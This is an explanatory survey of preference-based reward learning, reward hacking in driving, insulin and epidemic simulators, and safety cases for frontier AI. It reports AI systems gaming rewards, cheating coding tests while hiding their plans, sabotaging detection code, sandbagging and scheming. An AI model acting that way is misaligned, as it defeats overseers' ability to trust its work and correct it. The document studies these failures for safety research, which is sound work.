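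### Fitting a reward to comparisons

Preference learning avoids demonstrations. A person looks at two trajectories, A and B, and says which is better. The researchers then fit a reward function R so that the preferred one is more probable under

P(A preferred to B) = exp R(A) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B))))

Only the difference in reward matters. If the rewards are equal, the probability is 0.5, and a difference of 2 makes it 0.88.

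Suppose a car is behind a slow lorry. In trajectory A it stays there, making 1 unit of progress with no risk. In trajectory B it overtakes through a narrow gap, making 3 units of progress with 2 units of risk. If the current weights are 1 for progress and −0.5 for risk, then R(A) = 1 and R(B) = 2, and the formula gives A a probability of 0.27. The person chooses A. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the formula gave to the person's choice, here 1.31. Changing the weight on risk to −2 makes R(B) = −1, which raises the probability of A to 0.88 and lowers the loss to 0.13. Training makes many such adjustments, each small, over all the comparisons at once.

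The formula is much older than either field. The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published it in 1952 as a way to rank things by comparing them in pairs. Chess ratings use nearly the same idea.

### Two papers from the summer of 2017

In June 2017, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) applied this formula to Atari games and simulated robots. A month later, *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) applied it to driving. Sadigh's Berkeley thesis, *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (2017), gives a fuller account of the driving work.

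| | Driving paper | Games and robots paper |
|---|---|---|
| Reward function | Weighted sum of five hand-chosen features | Average of three neural networks |
| What the person compares | Two trajectories in the same traffic scene | Two clips of 1 to 2 seconds, usually from different starting points |
| Where the pairs come from | The computer constructs them | The agent's own behaviour during training |
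| Answers from people | 10 per participant, added to a reference starting point | 700 for robot tasks, 5,500 for games |

The five driving features covered the edges of the road, the lane, speed, heading and the distance to the other car. Sadigh and colleagues wanted to learn the weights from as few questions as possible, so they had the computer generate a new pair for each question, designed to rule out as many candidate weights as it could. They show that this means choosing the question whose two answers are equally likely given current beliefs about the weights. In a test with a simulated user whose true weights they knew, 200 such questions brought the estimate close to those weights, and random questions did much worse.

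This rule is flawed because two identical trajectories also produce a 50:50 answer, and nobody learns anything from comparing them. In 2019 Sadigh, Erdem Bıyık and others switched to information gain, which is zero for identical trajectories. Gal and his colleagues had used the same measure, mutual information, to choose which skin lesions to label.

The test with real people was less conclusive. Participants preferred driving based on their learned weights to driving based on altered weights. But most participants had very similar learned weights, so the study did not show that the method could capture an individual's taste. Sadigh attributed the similarity to the limited features and simulator.

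Christiano and colleagues used more human comparisons so that they could train agents on more complex tasks. While the agent practised, contractors compared clips of its behaviour, and their answers updated the reward networks. Each comparison took a contractor 3 to 5 seconds. In the robot tasks, agents trained with 700 comparisons nearly matched agents trained on the true reward. Results on the games were more mixed, although feedback covered less than 1% of the agents' experience.

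The experiments also included driving, in the racing game Enduro. An agent exploring at random rarely passes another car. Contractors rewarded any progress towards passing, and the agent did better than one that the researchers trained with the same kind of algorithm on the game's own score. An agent also learned, from about 1,300 comparisons, to stay level with the other cars, which the game never rewards.

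The two papers treat human error differently. In the formula above, the chance of a mistake falls towards zero as the difference in reward grows. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time even when the choice is clear, which lowers the 0.88 in the lorry example to 0.9 × 0.88 + 0.05, or 0.84. This is more realistic, because someone labelling several thousand clips will get some easy ones wrong.

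They also tried collecting all the comparisons at the beginning of training. In Pong, the resulting agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, so it played very long rallies. The learned reward was accurate only for the clumsy early behaviour that people had judged, so this was reward hacking caused by distribution shift.

The formula hardly changed when OpenAI researchers, including Christiano, applied the method to language models such as InstructGPT. An answer y to a prompt x replaced the clip, and a score r(x, y) from a network that takes both as input replaced the reward R.

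### Parallel work from the same ancestors

The reference lists suggest that neither 2017 paper borrowed from the other. Christiano and colleagues do not cite the driving paper, and Sadigh's thesis, finished that summer, does not cite theirs. Both lists include earlier work on learning from preferences by Akrour, Wilson, Fürnkranz, Sugiyama, Wirth and Daniel, each with colleagues. Christiano and colleagues say they follow Akrour's basic approach and Wilson's query method. Little of that earlier work is about cars; Sugiyama's paper, for example, is about dialogue systems.

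As with causal confusion, it is harder to show that the two groups worked entirely independently. Christiano and Sadigh overlapped as doctoral students at Berkeley, in different parts of computer science. Christiano's paper cites work that Dragan co-wrote, and the closing chapter of Sadigh's thesis, on open challenges, cites the 2016 alignment agenda that Christiano co-wrote. The groups could have talked, but the earlier work they both drew on explains the resemblance well enough.

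The separation did not last. Bıyık and Sadigh cite both 2017 papers in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2018).

Researchers tried out a general technique for learning goals from people in several settings, including driving. The version later used to train language models came through games and simulated robots rather than cars, so InstructGPT would probably look the same if Sadigh's driving work had never existed.

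### Assistance games

Christiano and colleagues cite Dragan for a 2016 paper she wrote with Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and Pieter Abbeel, all at Berkeley. It introduced cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, now usually called an assistance game. In such a game, a person and a robot act in the same world and receive the same reward, but only the person knows what the reward is.

An assistance game changes how both the person and the robot should act. In ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, the expert acts as if nobody were watching. In an assistance game, the person may do better by acting to teach the robot, such as by driving a clearer line through a bend than necessary, and the robot should expect this. The robot also has reason to ask questions and, as in the off-switch game, to accept correction. Christiano and colleagues describe their method as a special case in which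 the person can only state preferences.

Sadigh's thesis also treats a car and a human driver as players in a game. Each player's reward is hidden from the other, but the car can probe by edging towards the next lane to test whether the driver there is paying attention. It completes the merge only if the driver makes room. Unlike the robot in an assistance game, the car has a reward of its own, for reaching its destination. The thesis does not cite the 2016 paper, even though Dragan worked on both projects and they were in the same building, so reference lists can miss close connections.

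### Four careers

Dragan is the clearest case in this history of a person who worked on both cars and alignment. Her robotics doctorate at Carnegie Mellon was on robot movements that people can easily interpret. According to an older biography, *Anca Dragan*, she worked at Berkeley and also advised the Waymo team responsible for predicting traffic and planning the car's path. In a later one, on the conference site Underline, she mentions consulting for Waymo for six years on how to deploy a safety-critical system that relies more and more on learning. She also helped lead the Center for Human-Compatible AI, the alignment research centre that Russell founded at Berkeley. A profile by the research organisation FAR.AI, also titled *Anca Dragan*, lists her as Director of AI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind.

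Her reasons were unusual in alignment. On the Future of Life Institute's *Anca Dragan* page, she writes that she is "highly skeptical" that current progress will extrapolate to general AI soon. She worries that designers can't prevent damaging side effects even in narrow systems, a concern that a driving engineer would recognise. The page may well predate her move to Google DeepMind.

Sadigh moved to Stanford, and gave a talk at the University of Maryland that covered both preference learning and the effects of self-driving cars on society. She co-examined David Lindner's doctoral thesis at ETH Zurich, *Algorithmic Foundations for Safe and Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023). Hadfield-Menell now runs an alignment group at MIT. In 2023 he, Dragan, Sadigh, Bıyık and Lindner wrote *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*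 with 27 others. It is a long critique of the method, which was by then standard for language models.

W. Bradley Knox moved in the opposite direction, from human feedback to cars. With Peter Stone at the University of Texas at Austin, he developed TAMER, in which a person trains an agent by signalling approval or disapproval as it acts. Christiano and colleagues cite it. Knox later studied rewards for driving with researchers at Bosch, the car-parts company, then returned to preferences and objected to the formula.

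The formula assumes that people compare the rewards collected within each clip. Suppose two clips show a car driving at the same speed on an empty road, one towards its destination and the other away from it. If the reward is −1 for every second spent travelling, the clips are tied, but most people would prefer the car that is going the right way. Knox and his colleagues argued that people judge how far each clip falls short of the best possible behaviour. Dragan co-wrote a paper with him about what goes wrong when researchers ignore this, and Sadigh worked with him on a training method based on his account. Robotics and alignment are clearly connected here through coauthored papers.

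Funding also connects the fields. In *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024) continue the work on choosing good questions for teaching robots. The group, which includes Russell, Dragan and Bıyık, received funding from the US Navy's research office and Open Philanthropy, a major funder of alignment research.

### Reward functions that approve of crashes

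Learning a reward is attractive because writing one is hard. Abbeel and Ng noted in 2004 that engineers often adjust a reward by hand until the behaviour looks right. In Sadigh's own experiments, the robot car's hand-written reward balanced safety against reaching a goal, and she reports that in some cases it made the car collide, drive off the road or swerve within its lane.

Knox, Stone and three Bosch researchers examined the problem systematically in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021). They proposed eight checks, applied them to reward functions from published research on driving, and found flaws in nearly all of the functions.

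The most telling check is to calculate how often a car could crash before the reward function scored driving below staying parked. Suppose arriving is worth 10, crashing −50 and staying parked 0. If p is the chance of arriving, driving is worth 10p − 50(1 − p) on average, which is positive whenever p is above 5/6. The function would therefore score driving above staying parked even for a car that crashed on almost one trip in six. To lower that limit to one crash in 100,000 trips, the penalty would have to be about a million. Designers have a practical reason to avoid such a large penalty, since an agent that crashes constantly at the start of training may then learn never to move.

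Even the strictest reward function that Knox and his colleagues could test this way would have allowed a car to crash about 2,000 times as often as they estimated drunk teenage drivers do. None of these systems was on the road, and the researchers who wrote the rewards mostly wanted to compare learning algorithms, but apparently nobody had calculated the crash rates that the rewards allowed.

Another check in the paper by Knox looks for loopholes that invite reward hacking. The survey by Ji and colleagues cites this paper, so a finding about driving did enter the alignment literature, if only as one reference among hundreds.

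### Reward hacking in traffic, insulin and epidemics

Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt studied such loopholes in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022). They trained agents on four simulated tasks (controlling traffic, dosing insulin, setting rules during an epidemic and playing an Atari game) using nine slightly wrong rewards, and measured the right reward separately. Steinhardt had co-written both the 2016 and 2021 agendas.

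In one traffic task, cars have to merge onto a motorway, and the agent controls some of them. The true aim is to keep journeys short, but the agent is rewarded for average speed. Suppose ten cars are on the motorway and two are on the slip road. If the two merge, all twelve slow to 20 metres per second. If the agent stops a car on the slip road and blocks it, the ten continue at 30 and the two stand still, for an average of 25. Blocking earns a higher reward, even though the two blocked cars never finish their journeys. In the experiment, smaller networks merged normally, while larger ones learned to block the slip road.

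The paper's main result was that more capable agents often earned more of the stated reward and less of the true one. The change was sometimes abrupt, so tests on a weaker agent would have given no warning. Pan and his colleagues proposed using anomaly detectors to compare a new agent's behaviour with a trusted one's, but no detector they tried was reliable in every task.

Cassidy Laidlaw, Shivam Singhal and Dragan reused the traffic, insulin and epidemic tasks in *Correlated Proxies*, a 2025 machine-learning conference paper. They wanted a definition of reward hacking that didn't depend on intuition. Their definition starts with a reasonable existing policy and a stated reward that is correlated with the true reward in the situations that policy encounters. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the stated reward makes the true reward lower than it was under that policy.

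The definition leads to a guarantee. Measure both rewards in standard deviations under the existing policy, and let r be their correlation. If the new policy raises the stated reward by G, then

true gain ≥ (G − √((1 − r²) χ²)) / r

where χ² measures how far the new policy's mix of situations and actions has moved from the old one's. With r = 0.8, G = 2 and χ² = 6.25, the true reward must rise by at least 0.6. If χ² is 25, the bound is −1.25, and the apparent improvement could be a loss. The practical advice is to penalise χ² during training.

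Developers of language models already penalise drift, but they usually measure it action by action, which can miss small changes that add up. Turning a car's steering wheel one degree further than usual is a tiny change at any given moment, but after ten seconds the car has left the road. Penalising changes in the situations the system ends up in generally protected the true reward better, both in the simulators and in an experiment with a language model.

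In these two papers, cars and medicine mostly provided places to test ideas, rather than the ideas themselves. Neither paper's argument depends on anything specific to roads or diabetes. But the simulators did contain useful knowledge from both fields. The insulin task is derived from a model of human metabolism that the Food and Drug Administration accepts in place of some animal trials. For their "reasonable existing policy", Laidlaw and his colleagues could use a standard model of human driving and a standard type of insulin controller. Alignment researchers would have struggled to invent equally good defaults themselves.

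Some of the people were already connected here, too. The traffic software came from the Berkeley group of Alexandre Bayen, who had co-written one of the reachability papers in the 2016 agenda. Stone helped build the epidemic simulator.

### From simulated roads to software

Since 2025, alignment researchers have studied reward hacking mainly in language models that write code. In an OpenAI study that year, a model in training made its programs pass their tests without solving the problem, for example by ending the program before the tests could run. When the researchers penalised the model for writing down its plan to cheat, it often kept cheating without writing the plan down.

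A simulator has one advantage over this setting: its true reward is a formula. Nobody has a formula for good code or a helpful answer, so researchers use hidden tests, human review or a second, larger reward model as stand-ins for the true reward.

They accept the loss partly because coding is now the main work of the most capable agents, and partly because a language model can carry a bad habit from one task to another, while an agent that has learned only to block a slip road has no other task to carry it to. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks used in real training also behaved badly elsewhere. When asked to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of trials.

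## Safety cases

A developer has to decide whether the whole system is safe enough to use, even when it has a detector for unfamiliar inputs, a carefully learned reward and a person ready to press the off switch. Engineers in the nuclear, aviation and automotive industries justify that decision with a safety case. Alignment researchers began writing safety cases in 2024 and named the industries they had borrowed the idea from. It is less clear how much of the older practice they adopted.

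### From the top claim to the evidence

Suppose a hospital wants software that checks chest X-rays as they arrive and moves those with a suspected collapsed lung to the front of the radiologists' queue. The hospital's safety team starts with the claim that sorting the queue this way is acceptably safe. No test can settle a claim that broad, so the team breaks it into narrower claims until each is specific enough for a test result or a record to support it.

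Engineers usually draw the result as a diagram. Researchers at the University of York developed one of the two common notations, Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). The other, Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE), owes much to Robin Bloomfield of City St George's, University of London. GSN has six kinds of building block and CAE only three, as Goemans, Buhl and colleagues explain in *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), but engineers can use either for the hospital's argument:

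| Part of the hospital's case | In GSN | In CAE |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting the queue with this software is acceptably safe | Goal | Claim |
| Adult patients, the present scanners, and a radiologist who reads every image within four hours | Context | Wording of the claim |
| Deal in turn with each way the software could harm a patient | Strategy | Argument |
| The team has found all the important ways | Assumption | Side-claim |
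| Radiologists still reach a missed collapsed lung in time | Sub-goal | Sub-claim |
| False alarms do not hold up other urgent images for too long | Sub-goal | Sub-claim |
| Queue records from a three-month trial | Solution | Evidence |

The argument matters as much as the evidence. Suppose the software found 92 of 100 collapsed lungs in the trial. That figure does not show that radiologists reached the other eight in time. The team needs the queue records for that, and it also needs a reason to think next year's queue will resemble the trial's. Engineers use "defeater" to mean a reason to doubt a claim even though the evidence for it is accurate. One defeater here is that radiologists who have come to trust the software might take longer to open the images it has not flagged.

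### From a reactor fire to robotaxis

The UK nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965 in response to the 1957 fire at the Windscale reactor, as Habli, Hawkins and colleagues recount in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025). Regulators began to set goals and require operators to show how they met them, instead of checking compliance with detailed rules. This suited technologies that changed faster than the rules. Other British industries followed after disasters including the explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988 and, most recently, the Grenfell Tower fire in 2017.

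A safety case can also hide a danger. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found that the people who prepared the case had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the work as a paper exercise. There is little hard evidence that safety cases reduce accidents. According to Habli and colleagues, who favour the approach, industries have adopted safety cases because they seem sensible, not because anyone has conclusively shown that they work.

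The English National Health Service has long required makers of health software to write a clinical safety case, supported by a log of hazards. In a 2016 review, Mark Sujan, Ibrahim Habli and others compared six UK industries to assess whether healthcare providers should use safety cases more widely. They concluded that healthcare might do better to use safety cases to set out risks than to prove to a regulator that a service is safe.

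The main standard for self-driving cars is UL 4600, first published in the United States in 2020. Its principal author was Philip Koopman, who later wrote with Widen about robotaxis blocking emergency crews. UL 4600 requires the developer of a fully automated vehicle to produce a safety case, but does not set particular road tests or a pass mark. It lists many hazards and pitfalls for the developer to consider, and calls for an independent assessment. Once the vehicles are on the road, the developer also has to track measurements tied to individual claims in the case. For example, if a claim assumes that the car rarely brakes hard for no reason, and the fleet's records show otherwise, the developer has to revisit the case.

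Francesca Favarò and colleagues described Waymo's approach in *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (2023). Their top-level goal is the absence of unreasonable risk, the same standard as in the United Nations rules of 2026. They separate hazards in the car's design, its driving and the running of the service. They also expect the company to judge whether its own case is credible, including whether it chose good enough criteria.

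### The route into alignment

In March 2024 Joshua Clymer, Nick Gabrieli, David Krueger and Thomas Larsen published *Safety Cases*, which introduced many alignment researchers to the method. The paper described the safety case as a way six UK industries presented evidence, and cited the 2016 healthcare review for this. Alignment researchers therefore learned of the practice partly through medicine, although they used only the review's survey of other industries.

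Clymer and his co-authors sorted the possible arguments into four types:

- **Inability:** the system could not cause the harm even without safeguards.
- **Control:** it could not cause the harm with the existing safeguards in place.
- **Trustworthiness:** it could cause the harm but would not.
- **Deference:** people rely on the judgement of AI advisers that have earned their trust.

Later that year, *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) proposed using safety cases in company decisions and regulation. "Frontier AI" means general-purpose systems at least as capable as the most advanced ones in use. The paper cites Waymo's paper as evidence that makers of autonomous vehicles already use safety cases.

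The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), then called the AI Safety Institute, started a research programme on safety cases in 2024. Geoffrey Irving, who had commented on drafts of the semantic entropy paper, announced it. AISI took its definition of a safety case from a Ministry of Defence standard. Nobody could write a full safety case for systems much more advanced than those of the day, so AISI planned "sketches" that would assume the missing research had succeeded and show what that research would need to prove. The announcement also mentions "Observational Design Domains", apparently a slip for *operational* design domains, which is what self-driving car engineers call the conditions in which a car is designed to drive itself.

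Two later AISI pages cite both Waymo's paper and the healthcare review: *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* and *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, a post by Buhl, Hilton and colleagues. Both pages list the two works among sources showing that many industries use safety cases, but neither page uses a technique from them.

Bloomfield's influence was larger, and it brought a method developed for vehicles into alignment research. In 2021 he and four colleagues published safety case templates for autonomous systems, developed mainly for vehicles. Goemans and colleagues write that these templates influenced the structure of their own, and they cite the same paper for the idea of a defeater. They also thank Bloomfield for comments.

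### Arguing that a model is not capable enough

Goemans and colleagues, from AISI and the Centre for the Governance of AI, wrote a template for arguing that a model gives cyberattackers no unacceptable help. It runs as follows:

1. Divide the overall risk into domains, and take cyberattacks as one of them.
2. Separate conventional attacks from novel ones that resemble nothing seen before.
3. For conventional attacks, list risk models, each made up of an attacker, a method and a target. In the main example, someone with technical skills but no security training uses the model to find weaknesses in critical national infrastructure.
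4. Choose tasks that stand in for the real attack. The template uses capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player has to break into a test system and find a hidden string.
5. Set a pass mark by measuring how well people at different levels of skill do on these tasks.
6. Test the model on its own, with human hints, or as an assistant to volunteers.
7. Show that the testers got the best performance they could out of the model.

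The developer needs to test only the easiest dangerous attacks, because a model that fails at those will probably fail at harder ones too.

Suppose non-experts solve 10% of the tasks unaided and 18% with the model's help, while trained apprentices solve 35%. The model has not raised the non-experts to the apprentices' level, so the sub-claim holds. But it holds only if the tasks resemble real systems, the volunteers try as hard as real criminals would, and nobody outside the company can get much more out of the model than the testers did. Goemans and colleagues attach defeaters to assumptions like these. For example, a company in a hurry to launch may choose tasks that its model performs badly on, and a hostile state may have private records of software weaknesses to train the model on.

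Because nobody can list novel attacks in advance, the template relies on the developer to monitor for them, revise the safety case when one appears and take the model offline in an emergency. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that harm could come too quickly for these measures to work, that a developer has strong reasons not to shut down its own product, and that nobody can recall a model once its weights are public.

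The template suited the models of 2024 better than today's. Goemans and colleagues thought it very unlikely that models of that time could sandbag, meaning deliberately do badly on a test. AISI warned that confidence in an inability argument should fall as scores approach the pass mark. Developers would then have to argue that their safeguards work, or that a model able to do harm would not do it.

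### Arguing from how a model learned

In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), Buhl, Pfau and colleagues tried to argue that a capable system would not do harm. In debate, which Irving and two colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue over a question and a person decides which one won. The hope is that a person who could not find a superhuman system's mistake could still recognise it once an equally capable opponent pointed it out.

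The agent in the sketch does AI research for the company that built it. It works inside a sealed datacentre for, say, 12 hours and sends out something like a research paper, then the company resets the datacentre. The main worry is that the agent will sabotage the research, for example by reporting false results. Buhl and colleagues defend four claims. They count the agent as honest if its answers are correct.

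1. **Training has taught the agent to play the debate game almost as well as possible.** The agent might avoid trying certain winning arguments because it does not want training to reinforce them. Ruling this out would take "exploration guarantees", and Buhl and colleagues do not know how to get them.
2. **An agent that plays this well gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases, ε′.** They compare debate with an imaginary process that follows up every possible argument and counterargument, which would take far too long to run. A single debate stands in for the whole process, much as one game of Go between strong players is evidence of who is better. This needs a proof that a debater cannot win with a false argument whose flaw is too hard to find. It also needs human judges without serious systematic biases.
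3. **The error rate stays below a slightly higher limit, ε, once the agent is in use.** Debate training continues throughout, so the agent keeps adapting to new kinds of work.
4. **The company can tolerate errors at rate ε.** Buhl and colleagues assume the worst about every error, as if a very competent enemy had chosen it.

The fourth claim depends on how many bad actions the agent would need to cause a disaster. Suppose it takes 1,000 actions between resets and would need 20 bad ones. At an error rate ε of 0.1%, it takes about one bad action, too few for a disaster. At 5%, it takes about 50, and the argument fails. The argument also fails wherever a single bad action could be disastrous, however low the error rate.

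Buhl and colleagues left some of the evidence boxes in their diagrams empty, including the one for whether small inaccuracies in the debate could change its outcome. They do not think anyone could yet make a strong safety case on this basis. But their sketch identifies the missing results precisely enough for researchers to work on them, which is why AISI commissioned such sketches from its own staff and others.

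### Outside reviewers examine a real model's case

In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case for an existing model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The first step is the premise that a model would need both the stealth of the most skilled people and some awareness of its own situation to cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals. The second step is a set of test results suggesting that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the required level of at least one of these. If both steps are right, the model cannot cause severe harm in this way.

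*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) reports a review of that case by the standards of safety engineering. Six people spent about a day a week on the review for three months. They praised Google DeepMind for publishing an unusually explicit argument but found gaps at nearly every level. The case did not define "severe harm" or specify whether "the model" included tools and long-term memory, or which of Google's roughly 185,000 employees would use it. The reviewers judged that the tests gave only weak support to the claim that the model lacked the abilities needed for scheming in actual use.

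To decide how strict to be, the reviewers borrowed a car-industry scheme that rates a hazard by its severity, how often people are exposed to it and whether anyone can control it. The harm was severe by definition, exposure could be wide if the model was in use across Google, and control was uncertain. They concluded that the case needed to be highly rigorous.

The reviewers also looked for severe harm that had required no stealth. Their best example is the faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024. Another is a software error that cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes in 2012. Knight's loss falls short of the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm, but the damage from the CrowdStrike outage easily exceeds it. The outage was an accident, so it does not directly refute a claim about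 scheming models, but it shows that one bad change can get past ordinary checks and do enormous damage before anyone can undo it.

The review may be harsh in holding the safety case to the standard for a decision to deploy a model. The reviewers acknowledged that they could not tell whether Google DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment or had meant it only as research.

### What developers require in late 2026

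Google DeepMind's first framework, in 2024, included a mitigation level that called for a safety case checked by a red team, a group that tries to break the safeguards. Version 3.0, from September 2025, called for safety case reviews before external launches of models that reach certain dangerous capabilities, and extended the practice to some large internal deployments. OpenAI's 2025 framework called for reports on capabilities and safeguards, which serve a similar purpose but are not called safety cases.

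Anthropic has moved away from requiring a case for safety. Its 2024 policy included processes that it described as inspired by safety case methods. In early February 2026, it still required an "affirmative case" about misalignment once a model crossed a certain threshold for automating AI research. Two weeks later it replaced the whole policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, was still the current version on 2 December.

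Anthropic's new policy requires a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report must cover the threats considered, the evidence, the safeguards, the remaining risk and whether the benefits justify it. The policy also recommends that all developers of dangerous models make the "strong arguments" it describes, but Anthropic does not commit to doing so on its own. It does promise to require such an argument, and to delay development if necessary, when it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one.

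Even so, Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, looks a good deal like a safety case. Its chapter on misalignment contains eight numbered claims, several with sub-claims. One claim, that the company's analysis of threats is sufficient, serves as a side-claim. A list of limitations serves as a list of defeaters, including the possibility that models recognise tests more often than the company believes. The conclusion differs from that of a safety case because the report estimates how large the risk is and does not have to show that it is acceptably small.

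GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that company frameworks have also served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. California's law requires large developers to publish a framework, but it does not require a regulator to accept a safety case before a model is released.

### The critique from York

The most detailed criticism comes from the university where GSN began. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) surveyed 13 documents on safety cases for frontier AI. Their criticism starts from the documents' main justification, that safety cases have worked in dangerous industries. This justification no longer applies if alignment researchers leave out the methods those industries rely on.

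Feakins and colleagues object mainly to the timing of alignment safety cases. In established practice, engineers begin a safety case when they begin designing the system and maintain it until they retire the system. Alignment researchers mostly write theirs for deployment, to argue that a finished model is safe because tests found nothing wrong. Feakins and colleagues reply that an aircraft is safe because of decisions its engineers made throughout development, not because test aircraft didn't crash. They would expect a case to cover choices such as filtering dangerous material out of training data or avoiding designs that make a model's reasoning harder to read.

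This is fair to the cyber template, which states in a footnote that it focuses on deployment. It is less fair to the debate sketch, also among the 13, because most of that argument is about how the company trains the agent, and the training continues during deployment.

Another objection is that some claims rest on evidence with no argument connecting the two. Feakins and colleagues give the example of the cyber template's claim that novel attacks pose no unacceptable risk. They are right, because monitoring and an emergency plan do not show this, and the template does not explain why they would be enough. But the template does give an argument at most other levels, so the fault is local.

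Feakins and colleagues also object to "risk cases", which argue that a system is dangerous. Clymer and colleagues suggested that regulators review a risk case alongside the safety case, and the *International AI Safety Report* repeated the suggestion. According to Feakins and colleagues, safety engineers had already considered risk cases, and authorities such as the Ministry of Defence had rejected them. Haddon-Cave had proposed them after the Nimrod disaster to replace safety cases rather than accompany them, because he thought a different name would discourage people from assuming safety at the start. Opposing cases may still be useful. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues followed guidance from within safety engineering to write three "counter-cases" against Google DeepMind's argument, and found that they exposed new problems.

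Several other points concern how alignment researchers have read the older literature:

- Clymer and his co-authors proposed turning good safety arguments into hard standards, although industries had adopted safety cases partly to get away from fixed rules.
- One paper proposed a "national security safety case", although safety and security have traditionally been separate fields with different methods.
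- AISI researchers implied that arguments about a company's culture matter only for less capable systems. Feakins and colleagues think they matter more as systems become more capable and harder to understand.
- Another group of AI safety researchers took the Ministry of Defence's rules to mean that testing can stop once a developer has one convincing case.

Feakins and colleagues surveyed 13 documents on safety cases. None had gone through formal peer review, which they attribute to how fast the field moves. Two of the documents are company policies, which journals would not review. The other 11 include the papers that government-backed reports now cite as authorities on safety cases.

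Feakins and colleagues also drew their own GSN case for two hazards, a model that deceives its developers and a model that helps people make weapons of mass destruction. For each hazard, they list controls during development, at deployment and afterwards, which covers more of a system's life than most of the work they criticise. But their evidence consists of published research on various models, so the diagram shows how to organise a case, not that any particular system would pass.

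Safety cases also have difficulty with extreme risks. British safety law requires companies to reduce risk until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. When the possible harm is human extinction, this rule would justify almost any further expense, because a one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people is equivalent to 8,000 expected deaths. If the harm counts as infinite, a company could never stop reducing the risk. Feakins and colleagues nevertheless suggest that the rule helps in such cases.

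### The BIG argument

Habli and colleagues had already proposed a way to fit frontier models into ordinary safety engineering. They call it the BIG argument, for balanced, integrated and grounded, and draw it in GSN with four connected parts:

- an ethical argument, which weighs safety against values such as fairness and personal autonomy
- an argument about the whole system around the model, such as a vehicle or a hospital procedure
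- an argument about any model trained for one purpose, such as spotting pedestrians
- an argument about any general-purpose model, including its dangerous capabilities and safeguards

Work such as the cyber template would support only the last of these. The BIG argument also requires the parts to connect. One of its examples is a system that recommends treatment for sepsis in intensive care. A drug that raises blood pressure can harm a patient whose pressure is already high, so the engineers penalise the model in training for recommending it to such patients. The safety case should let a reader trace that penalty back to the clinical danger.

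Habli and colleagues think that a general-purpose model cannot by itself help anyone make a biological weapon, because the harm also requires a person with bad intentions and the necessary materials. For misuse, this is a good reason to study the whole setting. The argument is less reassuring for an agent that writes and runs code inside the company that built it, since the agent may need no human accomplice. The surrounding system still matters in that case, because the damage the agent can do depends on its permissions and on who checks its work.

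### Risk reports and missing failure data

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control untrusted AI systems, made a different objection in 2025. In a post calling for companies to focus transparency on risk reports instead of safety cases, he argued that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects", as Feakins and colleagues report. He would rather developers concentrate on collecting evidence. A company that has to argue that its model is safe has a reason to stop looking for evidence once it has a good argument, whereas one that has to estimate the risk can publish its estimate even if it is high.

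Feakins and colleagues see this as a version of their own complaint. They think a proper safety case gathers evidence of risk throughout development, and that Greenblatt has described what happens when people do it badly. The Nimrod safety case supports both sides. It was poor by the profession's own standards, but that profession had decades of practice, so AI companies new to the method could easily do the same. The 2016 healthcare review, which Habli co-wrote, had also favoured using safety cases to set out risks rather than to prove safety. That is close to what Greenblatt wants and to what Anthropic now publishes.

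Alignment researchers can also answer that they lack the evidence older safety cases rest on. Buhl and colleagues give the example of a possible target of less than a one in ten million chance per year that a system causes an event killing at least 1,000 people. To show this with 95% confidence from experience alone, a developer would need about 30 million years of operation without such an event (3 ÷ 10⁻⁷).

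Nuclear engineers can estimate the probability of a rare accident without waiting for one to happen. If each of two emergency pumps fails once in 1,000 attempts, and the failures are independent, both will fail once in a million attempts. Engineers have measured how often pumps fail, but nobody has comparable figures for how often a language model misleads its overseers. Nor does anyone have a reason to treat two safeguards as independent when the same model might defeat both. Goemans and colleagues chose not to set a numerical limit because nobody could yet evaluate one reliably.

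Frontier AI developers also have no equivalent to the published standards from which a carmaker can take many of its safety requirements. Feakins and colleagues concede this, and they expect many quantitative methods to transfer poorly.

The lack of failure data is a good reason for alignment researchers not to copy the calculations of nuclear engineers, but they should still keep a log of hazards, describe the system and its users, and start the safety case before training, none of which requires such data. UL 4600 calls for this kind of work without setting a numerical pass mark, and it was written when driverless cars had little track record.

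### What crossed over

Alignment researchers adopted the term "safety case" and the UK Ministry of Defence's definition of it. They also adopted the notation, mostly Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE), though Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues found that Google DeepMind's argument broke many of CAE's rules.

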